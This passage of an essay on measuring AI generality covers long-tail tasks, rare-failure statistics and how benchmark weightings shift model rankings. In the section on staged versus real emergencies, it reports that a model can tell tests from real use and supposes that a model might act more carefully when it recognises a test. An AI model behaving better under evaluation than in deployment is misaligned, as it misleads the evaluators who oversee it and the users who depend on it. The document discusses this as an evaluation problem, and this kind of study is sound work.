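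The study bears indirectly on premise 2. The researchers repeated and altered tasks from existing benchmarks, so they measured occasional failures on those tasks rather than success on rare kinds of task. An agent could be perfectly consistent on all 191 tasks and still fail on a request that neither benchmark contains.

METR's time horizons also distinguish occasional from reliable success. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens this model's horizon at least fivefold. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the ratio could be larger.

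METR estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve to success rates. If that curve held at higher success rates, and the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes. This extrapolation is too long to plan around, but it shows how little we can infer from a 50% horizon about work where one failure in a hundred is too many. Long tasks aren't necessarily rare, though. A two-week audit is routine for an accountant, and a doctor may need only a minute to recognise a rare poison.

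### Unfamiliar tasks can become easy quickly

Some unfamiliar tasks have become much easier for AI within months. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best like-for-like score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

This weakens a pessimistic version of premise 2, which holds that AI systems can do only what they have already seen many times. A player has to work out the rules of each new game, so the improvement probably reflects a skill that applies to many games. If similar skills exist for paid work, a system could improve on thousands of rare tasks at once. In the example with 100,000 kinds of task, a system that succeeds every time on the top 1,000 and 80% of the time on the rest scores 92%, without having practised any of the rare kinds.

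But the games are a favourable case because they have fixed rules, respond immediately to every move and let the player make mistakes without harming anyone. A robotaxi can't learn to cross a blacked-out city by trial and error, and an adviser can't test several replies on one suicidal caller. Developers also knew from March onward what sort of game to prepare for, but nobody can know in advance what an unprecedented emergency will involve.

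### Whether a general system may hand tasks over

Premise 3 seems too strict if it applies to people. A family doctor refers unusual heart conditions to a cardiologist, and a cardiologist would give poor tax advice. Both would fail at most tasks in the long tail, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If an AI system has to master the whole tail to count as general, no human is general either.

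A defender of the premise can reply that specialists rely on one another. The family doctor can ignore most of cardiology because cardiologists exist, and together people cover far more of the tail than any one of them. Whether an AI system may refer cases to others therefore depends on what is claimed for it. A system claimed to be as general as one person may do so, as that person would, but one claimed to do all the work people do may not, because it would be referring cases to the people it is supposed to replace. A few essential tasks left to people would then limit everything else.

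Copies of one model all have the same gaps, unlike the members of a profession. If one doctor has never heard of a certain poison, another may have, because they trained in different places and saw different patients. But if a model lacks that knowledge, asking another copy won't help. It is therefore more important for a widely used system to cover the tail than for any one person to do so, although an organisation could reduce the problem by using several different models.

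Another objection to premise 3 is that knowing when to hand over a case is itself a valuable competence. Suppose an agent would fail on 100 of 1,000 cases, and its staff have time to take over 150. If the agent can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, it might hand over 90 of those 100, leaving 10 failures. If it picks 150 cases at random, it hands over about 15 of the 100 and leaves 85 failures.

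Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability, which they call discrimination, by checking whether agents were more confident about their successes than their failures. It differs from calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the success rate. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which cases to hand over. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it hasn't improved noticeably, and in some of the most recent models it has got worse.

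Driverless cars depend on more than their own driving ability. Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but don't directly control them, and about half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). With one agent for about 43 cars, the cars must be doing most of the driving themselves. Karpathy suspected that robotaxi companies had moved the human driver out of sight instead of removing him, but he told Patel that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

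Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how often remote workers step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, had all refused to disclose this. It also describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

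In that case the car's request reached a person, who gave a bad answer. In the power cut, many cars detected their own uncertainty but couldn't get an answer in time. An evaluator who gives credit for handovers therefore has to test the whole process, including what happens when many copies of a system request help at once. Pulling over is usually a safe fallback for one car, but hundreds of parked cars might block an escape route during a fire.

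Evaluators could avoid much of the argument over premise 3 by reporting handovers separately. A system might complete 90% of cases alone, hand over 8% properly and fail on 2%. A reader who thinks a general system may refer cases to others would score it 98%, while a reader who wants to know whether it could work without people would score it 90%.

### What a high score on common tasks leaves open

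The conclusion of the long-tail argument needs less support than its premises suggest. In the 1/rank example, a system with a perfect score on the top 1,000 kinds of task could score anywhere from 62% to 100% overall, depending on how it does on the others. An evaluator who hasn't tested those others lacks the evidence to call the system general, even if premise 2 is false for that system and it would do well on them. The evaluator could get that evidence only by testing rare tasks, or by showing that success on common tasks reliably carries over to them.

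The long-tail argument doesn't show that any current system fails to be general, because that would also require results on long-tail tasks. Neither Waymo's 271 million miles nor the power cut establishes whether its cars would cope with an earthquake.

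## How to measure success on tasks that seldom occur

A random sample of ordinary work contains very few rare tasks. On the telephone health line, 2 cases in 1,000 are calls from suicidal people, so 10,000 random cases include about 20 of them. Suppose the system handles 10 of the 20 well. The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate s, measured on n cases, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

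If a system succeeds on half of 20 calls of a rare type, the 95% margin of error is 22 points, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 400 such calls, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, but if only one case in 500 is a call of this type, an evaluator would need about 200,000 random cases to collect that many.

The formula also relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that with fewer than a few hundred cases, it usually gives error bars that are far too small. If a system handles 19 of 20 callers well, the formula gives 95% plus or minus 10 points, which extends above 100%. An exact calculation gives a range from 75% to 99.9%. If the system handles all 20 well, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 calls are too few to establish the success rate with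 certainty.

### Testing rare tasks more often, then restoring the weights

The standard remedy is to *oversample*, which means giving rare tasks a larger share of the tests than they have of real cases. With a budget of 2,000 tests, the evaluator could run 400 of each of the five kinds. A plain average would then give suicidal callers a fifth of the weight. The evaluator can get the frequency-weighted score by working out the success rate for each kind and putting these rates into S = Σ wᵢsᵢ with the original weights. This is the same as weighting each test by its kind's share of real cases divided by its kind's share of tests. Each letter then has a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each suicidal caller a weight of 0.002 / 0.2 = 0.01.

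Giving a task a larger share of the tests makes the estimate of its success rate more precise, but only the task's weight determines how much that rate counts in the verdict. The next table gives the margins of error for system X under three ways of dividing the 2,000 tests.

| Division of the tests | Suicidal callers tested | Margin with frequency weights | Margin with frequency × harm weights |
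|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 0.9 points | 26 points |
| 400 of each kind | 400 | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Best for the harm weights | 1,183 | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |

In this example, dividing the tests equally barely reduces the precision of the frequency-weighted score, and it makes the harm-weighted score precise enough to use. The last row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each kind a number of tests proportional to w × √(s(1 − s)), so kinds with more weight or less predictable results get more tests. Letters get only 14, which makes the frequency-weighted score less precise. An evaluator who plans to publish scores under several weightings would do better with a nearly equal division.

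The rule requires a rough estimate of s before testing starts. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, gets one by running 5% of the questions on each ability. It then bases the number of further tests on how much the results vary and what each test costs, while the weights in the final score stay fixed.

Oversampling can save a great deal of work. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), choosing cases according to a model's own scores and then reweighting was about 8 to 12 times as efficient as random sampling. Dividing the cases into groups did not by itself improve efficiency. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests language models on money-laundering data. It appears to keep all the illicit transactions, and it uses about 2,100 sampled transactions to represent a million others. It also warns that the calculated error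 for a group can be zero even though the model's answers on the untested transactions may vary, which is the same problem as with the 20 perfect calls.

### Effective sample size

When a few tests carry most of the weight, the others add little information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of each individual test. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is simply the number of tests. Now take 2,000 random cases from the health line and weight them by harm. The sample has 1,200 letters with a weight of 1, 660 common complaints with 5, 120 drug questions with 50, 16 rare diagnoses with 500 and 4 suicidal callers with 5,000:

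n_eff = 38,500² / 104,317,700 ≈ 14

The evaluator's 2,000 tests provide about as much information as 14 equally weighted ones, an effective sample size (n_eff) of about 14. With 400 tests of each kind, n_eff rises to about 1,160. The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes results vary equally on every kind of task.

The same calculation gives the effective number of kinds of task. It is 5 when five kinds have equal weight, but only 2.9 with the harm weights. If one imagined disaster takes 98% of the weight, it falls to about 1.04. More tests would make such a score more precise, but it would still depend almost entirely on one kind of task.

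Tests also tell an evaluator less if they resemble one another. Suppose the health service produces its 400 crisis calls by writing 20 scripts and varying each one 20 times. If m tests share a script and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tests is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked how well formulas of this type predict real results. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, its score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. If calls from the same crisis script were that closely correlated, 400 calls would give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin would be back up to 19 points. Programming tasks from the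 same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04, and at that level the 400 calls would be equivalent to about 235. Without a pilot, the service cannot know which figure is closer for its scripts, so it should write as many separate scripts as it can.

### When there are no failures to count

Suppose a system handles all 400 crisis calls well. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*: after n tests with no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

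After 400 calls without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.75%. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT, a failure rate of 0.75% would affect 9,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then repairs the fault, the earlier successes no longer count in full, because they came from a different version of the system.

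*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. Ten million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below 30 per 100 million miles. Paddock, quoted in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*, said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

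Showing that a fleet is slightly *better* than people takes far longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5.4 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A gap of 11 is barely large enough to rule out luck, and the fleet would have only an even chance of showing a gap that large. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of 2016 tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release. Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles, but it did so by carrying passengers, which is consistent with that conclusion.

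One objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose a car either practically never kills anyone or kills as often as human drivers do. After 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who initially gave the second possibility a 10% chance would now give it 4%, and one who started at 50% would give it 27%. The objection is sound, but the result then depends on the evidence for the starting figure, and the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

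### Kinds of task that nobody has seen yet

Oversampling works only for tasks that the evaluator has thought to include. The *Good-Turing estimate* addresses the others. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, as part of their work on German ciphers. It estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind that has not come up before:

share of new kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

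If a service sorts 10,000 requests into kinds and finds 800 kinds that came up only once, about 800 / 10,000 = 8% of future requests should be of a kind it has never seen. This estimate comes from treating each logged request as if it were new and checking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. The kind is missing only for the 800 requests that were the sole examples of their kinds.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the estimate's error. With 10,000 cases, the error is at most about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the true share lies between 3% and 13%. The bound holds for any pattern of frequencies, and the error will usually be smaller.

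Estimating the share of future requests that will be of new kinds puts limits on a system's overall score. If the system succeeds on 95% of requests of familiar kinds and 8% of future requests are of new kinds, its frequency-weighted score must lie between 0.92 × 95 = 87.4%, if it fails all the new ones, and 87.4 + 8 = 95.4%, if it succeeds on all of them. The estimate can't narrow that range because it doesn't measure how well the system would do on the new kinds.

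It also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the number of kinds seen once, and therefore treats its own figures as upper limits. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds that appear in the data but only rarely. In recordings from wearable sensors, they counted 14 activities, then split them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement until they had 78 kinds. The share of cases belonging to kinds with too few examples rose with each split. With a still finer division, about 95% of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They found a similar share in hospital data and present this as evidence that the problem is general, but that data covered only 275 admissions, so most diagnoses were bound to be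 scarce.

Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each poorly covered kind of request by its risk. That makes sense for kinds seen once or twice, but nobody can say how much harm a failure would do on a kind that has never appeared. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future requests come from the same mix as past ones.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that widely used systems can fail in ways testers have almost no chance of seeing. The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed, but some researchers learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure.

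In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a given query will produce an unwanted behaviour, for instance by sampling many answers to it, and then measure how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour 1 time in 10⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10³. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should produce the behaviour 1 time in 10^2.25, or about 1 in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 time in 50. Jones and colleagues fit such a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

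Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider set of tests, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. The average error for those forecasts was about fiftyfold because some misses were enormous, though these mostly concerned tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler statistical model. All the tests used Anthropic models that are now old. The queries in the test and in the simulated deployment also came from the same source, so the study did not test what happens when users start asking different things.

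Sampling thousands of answers to each query is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by oversampling answers instead of tasks. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight them:

estimated failure rate = average of [ h(x) × p(x) / q(x) ]

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and q(x) is the probability that the copy does. If the original gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the copy gives it 1 time in 10, each occurrence in the copy's samples counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every answer the original can. It matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples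 were enough to measure failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a query's failure rate by several factors of ten, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

For still rarer failures, the available methods give different estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion on very small models. Some methods often found no failures and returned zero, while another tended to overestimate. The better choice depends on whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead tries to train agents so that a small test predicts their worst failures more accurately.

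OpenAI has checked forecasts of how often a model will misbehave against the rates seen after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst was off by a factor of 21, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when about 35 were observed. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the same rates as the previous model, although they did better on the behaviours whose rates changed most.

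Simulating conversations can easily miss the rare failures that matter most here. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

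### Staged emergencies and real ones

An evaluator who needs 400 crisis calls will probably have to stage most of them. Reweighting can correct for the number of staged calls, but not for how they differ from real ones. Suppose a system responds well to 95% of callers who say outright that they are suicidal and 60% of those who only hint at it. If 90% of the staged callers say so outright, the system scores 91.5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If only 30% of real callers do, its true success rate is 70.5%. The margin of error doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only random variation in the sample of staged calls.

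AI systems can also distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations. This doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when tested, and the tests covered coding, mathematics and misconduct, not crisis calls. But if a model were more careful when it recognised a test, its score would overstate how well it performs in real use.

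Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem, because GPT-5.2 labelled only 5% of the replayed conversations as tests. However, the replay covers only one reply. A frightened caller's next words would depend on that reply, so they can't be taken from a log. A service could use replayed calls to test whether a system recognises danger, and trained actors to test whether it can keep someone talking. It could then compare the staged calls with its records to check that enough of the staged callers only hint at danger.

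### When the harm is uncertain by a factor of ten

More tests narrow the estimate of how often a system fails, but not of how much harm each failure does. Suppose 400 tests put the failure rate with suicidal callers between 45% and 55%, and the harm per failure could be from 500 to 50,000 units, which is a tenth to ten times the 5,000 units in the health-line example. The expected harm per call then lies between 225 and 27,500 units, a 122-fold range. If the service ran 40,000 tests instead, the range would still be about 102-fold.

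When failures are too rare to observe, the forecast failure rate and the estimated harm per failure may each be wrong by a factor of ten. If both are too high or both too low, the expected harm is wrong by a factor of a hundred. After a few hundred good tests, a health service would probably learn more by finding out what happened to callers after calls that went badly than by running more tests, since most of the uncertainty is about those outcomes.

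## How much an AI system's score moves when the weights change

Even if an evaluator knows every success rate exactly, the score still depends on the weights. The easiest way to see how much is to start from equal weights and calculate how far any other set moves the score.

### What the size of the shift depends on

With n kinds of task, and s̄ for the plain average of the success rates, the shift is:

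S − s̄ = Σ (wᵢ − 1/n)(sᵢ − s̄) = n × Cov(w, s)

The *covariance*, Cov, is the average product of two deviations: how far each weight is from 1/n, and how far each success rate is from the system's own average. It is positive when the heavily weighted tasks are the ones the system does well. Splitting it into its parts gives:

shift = n × r × SD(w) × SD(s)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and r is the correlation between weights and success rates, which runs from −1 to 1. The score therefore shifts a lot only if the weights are unequal, success rates vary across tasks, and the two are correlated. If r or either SD is zero, the score doesn't change.

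For systems X and Y on the health line, with the shift measured from their equal-weight scores of 70.8% and 85.0%, the parts are:

| Weights | System | Largest possible shift (if r were 1 or −1) | r | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | X | 31.2 | 0.81 | +25.1 |
| Frequency | Y | 11.1 | 0.51 | +5.6 |
| Frequency × harm | X | 22.8 | −0.65 | −14.9 |
| Frequency × harm | Y | 8.1 | 0.20 | +1.6 |

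X's score moves more than Y's mainly because X's success rates are almost three times as spread out. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest success rates, so Y's score stays between 70% and 95% whatever the weights.

### When no weights can reverse a ranking

New weights can raise or lower two systems' scores without changing their ranking, which depends on the gap between the scores. If a and b are the success rates of systems A and B on each kind of task, the new weights change A's lead by n × Cov(w, a − b). If A is ten points better on every kind of task, then a − b is constant, the covariance is zero, and A leads by ten points under any weights.

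If A is at least as good as B on every kind of task, no weights can put B ahead, because every term wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) in the gap between their scores is zero or more. This *dominance rule* also holds for power means, which never fall when a success rate rises. If B is better at even one kind of task, some weights do put B ahead, since an evaluator could put all the weight on that kind. Those weights might be absurd, so it helps to ask how extreme the weights must be for B to lead.

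GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so no reweighting can put GPT-4 ahead. The two models tie only if all the weight goes to memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where their scores are equal.

However, dominance depends on how the evaluator divides the tasks. A system that is better at common complaints overall may be worse at rashes, and splitting the category would reveal that. Random error also hides dominance when the list of tasks is long. If system A is truly two points better on each of 50 kinds of task, but each measured difference has an independent random error of about four points, A has a 69% chance of scoring higher on any one kind and almost no chance of scoring higher on all 50.

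Changing the weights often leaves a ranking the same, even when the higher-ranked systems don't score higher on every task. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems that businesses use, groups its tasks into suites of different sizes. The larger suites are generally easier, so weighting every task equally, instead of every suite, raises all the scores but doesn't change the ranking.

### Weights based on human intelligence

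Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities 10% of the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds objects that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas one that can't store new memories can't build on experience. Equal weights treat the two failings as equally serious. His own weights combine two measures of how central each ability is:

w = λg + (1 − λ)d

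Here g reflects the ability's correlation with general ability in human test results, and d reflects its role as a bottleneck for other abilities. Reynolds lets λ vary from 0.6 to 0.9, so the test results always count for more than the judgments about bottlenecks. Evaluators would publish the equal-weight score next to the range of scores produced by varying λ. If the two were close, equal weighting would have made little difference to the score.

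The example that Reynolds plots is hypothetical, but anyone can apply his illustrative weights to the published scores of real models:

| Ability | Weight | GPT-4's success | Points | GPT-5's success | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 13% | 80% | 10.4 | 90% | 11.7 |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 60% | 7.2 | 100% | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 40% | 5.2 | 100% | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 14% | 0% | 0 | 70% | 9.8 |
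| Working memory | 12% | 20% | 2.4 | 40% | 4.8 |
| Memory storage | 7% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | 7% | 40% | 2.8 | 40% | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 8% | 0% | 0 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 0% | 0 | 60% | 4.8 |
| Speed | 6% | 30% | 1.8 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Total | 100% | | 29.8 | | 63.9 |

GPT-4 rises from 27 to 29.8 and GPT-5 from 57 to 63.9, which widens GPT-5's lead from 30 points to about 34. GPT-5 gains more because it does best at knowledge, mathematics, reading and reasoning, each of which has a weight above 10%. Assigning the same ten weights to the abilities in any order would give GPT-5 a score between 48.4 and 65.6.

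These weights make GPT-5's worst failing count for less. Memory storage gets 7% instead of 10%, so a system with no memory storage and perfect scores on everything else would get 93% instead of 90%. This is odd, because the proposal starts from the complaint that equal weights are too lenient about missing memory. The weight is lower partly because Reynolds splits storage and retrieval, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats as one ability. Together they get 14%, as much as reasoning.

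The proposed range for λ may also be too narrow. If g alone gave a system 66% and d alone gave it 56%, varying λ from 0.6 to 0.9 would produce scores from 62% to 65%, covering only three of the ten points between g and d. A more demanding check lets each ability's weight vary from 5% to 15%, as long as the total is 100%. GPT-5's score then ranges from 43.5% to 70.5% and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5 ranks higher under any of these weights, but its score is uncertain by 27 points.

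Reynolds regards his weights as provisional. He would like developers to weaken one ability at a time in an AI system and measure how much the others decline, so that the results can replace the assumptions taken from human test results. He notes that such experiments would be unethical on people.

### Families of related tasks

METR groups its software tasks into families of similar tasks, and some families are much larger than others. A family of 16 tasks would count 16 times as much as a single unrelated task if every task had equal weight, but only as much as that task if every family had equal weight. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so the family of 16 counts four times as much as the single task.

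Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of a family of 16 tasks and on 50% of four unrelated tasks, each treated as its own family. It scores 82% if every task counts equally, 58% if every family counts equally, and 70% if each family is weighted by the square root of the number of tasks in it. The best choice depends on how much the tasks in a family duplicate one another. By the formula for correlated tests, 16 tasks with a correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as four independent ones, so square-root weighting would suit that family well. If the correlation were close to 1, square-root weighting would still give the family too much weight.

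Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used this compromise to estimate METR's time horizons. They found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. They report that the fitted trend is not sensitive to how they weight the tasks.

This finding concerns the growth rate and doesn't show that each model's horizon stays the same when the weights change. If new weights made every horizon 1.5 times as long, the doubling time would still be 207 days, but models would reach any given horizon about 120 days earlier. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because choosing easier or harder tasks shifts the estimates for all models together. The models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation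 of about 0.73. By the gap formula, similar profiles make rankings less sensitive to weights.

The trend is also almost the same for the 80% horizons, which are four to six times shorter but double every 204 days.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks in 79 families. They proposed two new statistical models and tested how well each predicted success on task families not used to fit it. Both models did better than the older method chosen as a baseline on all four measures of accuracy under each of the three weightings, though the margins of error don't always rule out chance.

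One ranking of statistical methods depended on the weights. The baseline, a variant of METR's original method, beat the original in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The original won only on the accuracy of its 50% horizons when every task counted equally, and it lost on that measure under the other two weightings. Nguyen and Fithian do not report how the AI systems' horizons or ranking would change under each weighting.

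METR's estimates can depend on how its method relates task length to difficulty. The method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard for AI. Allowing for this changed the estimated time horizons of several systems in that range, in some cases by more than METR's margin of error.

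### Office work counted by hours and by price

Weighting the tasks changes the order of AI systems on *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Baidu. It contains 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a report or turning records into a spreadsheet. The researchers recorded how long each task took people, 2.3 hours on average, and gave each a price, $6.86 on average. Five AI models attempted the tasks, and a program checked the files they produced.

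The weighted scores in the paper are sums of hours and dollars. For example, GLM-5.2 completed work worth 30.13 hours. The 100 tasks took people about 232.4 hours in total and had a combined price of about $685.60, so dividing by those totals turns all the scores into percentages:

| | Every task equal | Weighted by hours | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
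| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

GLM-5.2 ranks first among the AI models when every task counts equally, fourth when tasks are weighted by hours, and third when they are weighted by price. MiniMax M3 ranks last with equal weights, third by hours, and last by price. Third place therefore depends on whether hours or price is used to measure economic value.

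Both weightings lower every score because people and models do worse on longer and more expensive tasks. MiniMax M3 loses only half a point when tasks are weighted by hours, presumably because its performance drops less on long tasks.

The reversal may not be reliable. GLM-5.2 originally led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.4 points on 100 tasks. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, each average has a margin of error of about 4 points, and neither the original order nor the new one is well established. The prices are also uncertain, since only about a fifth came from people who had paid for similar work, and experts estimated the rest.

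The human workers stay ahead under all three weightings, but the comparison favours them because Zhou and colleagues kept the best of at least two human attempts at each task. The human lead still doesn't satisfy the dominance rule, because people did best in most areas of work but not all. A weighting that counted only the other areas would put an AI model first.

Which model ranks first also depends on the pass mark the evaluator sets for each task. Among AI models, GLM-5.2 scored above 50% on the most tasks (14 of 100), but Qwen3.7-Plus scored above zero on the most (62). A manager who needs nearly finished work and one who only wants a usable start could therefore choose different models even if both weight every task equally.

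### GDPval with weights from national accounts

OpenAI's GDPval counts every occupation equally in its headline score. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) instead weights occupations by economic size. It weights each of the nine sectors by its share of GDP, then divides that weight among the sector's occupations by number of workers. Sales and management occupations each get 20% of the total weight, while lawyers get 1.5%.

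GLM 5.2 matched or beat the human expert on 128 of the 220 tasks, for an unweighted score of 58.2%. With the GDP weights, its score is 58.0%. The paper has no table comparing results with and without these weights, but it includes enough detail to calculate both scores for this model.

The change is tiny because GLM 5.2's success rates are hardly correlated with the weights, even though they range from 20% to 100% depending on the occupation and the weights are far from equal. The model does well at management tasks (79%) and badly at office and administrative ones (38%), and both groups have large weights, so their effects largely cancel out.

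Within a single field, the weights can change the score a lot. GLM 5.2 succeeded on 80% of the tasks for nurse practitioners, 60% for pharmacists and 20% for registered nurses, for a plain average of 53%. Weighting by employment lowers the average to 28%, because registered nurses greatly outnumber the other two groups. However, each occupation has only five tasks, and the 95% range for the weighted average is 8% to 63%.

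Zeinali and colleagues also compared five models by the dollar value of their successful work, following GDPval's method of pricing each task. With the GDP weights, the averages per task are:

| Model | Value per task |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $74.19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $67.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41.38 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $39.73 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35.88 |

The paper plots the unweighted totals against energy use, and its description implies that GPT-OSS 120B produced more value than Gemma 4 31B before weighting. The GDP weights therefore seem to swap third and fourth place, but the two models are only 4% apart after weighting, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

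### Which changes move a system across a pass mark

New weights change a verdict only if the pass mark lies between the old and new scores. The next table applies this to the published cases with scores under both sets of weights.

| Change of weights | Effect on ranking | Pass marks a system would cross |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities, from equal to Reynolds's weights | None possible | GPT-5 rises past any mark from 57% to 63.9% |
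| Office tasks, from equal to hours | GLM-5.2 falls from first to fourth among the AI models | GLM-5.2 falls below any mark from 17.9% to 13.0% |
| Office tasks, from equal to price | GLM-5.2 falls from first to third among the AI models | GLM-5.2 falls below any mark from 17.9% to 13.6% |
| GDPval, from equal to GDP | Third and fourth place apparently swap, by value of work | GLM 5.2 falls below only marks between 58.2% and 58.0% |

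The success rates invented for the health line are more extreme. At a pass mark of 80%, Y passes under all five original weightings, but X passes only if tasks are weighted by frequency or paid time.

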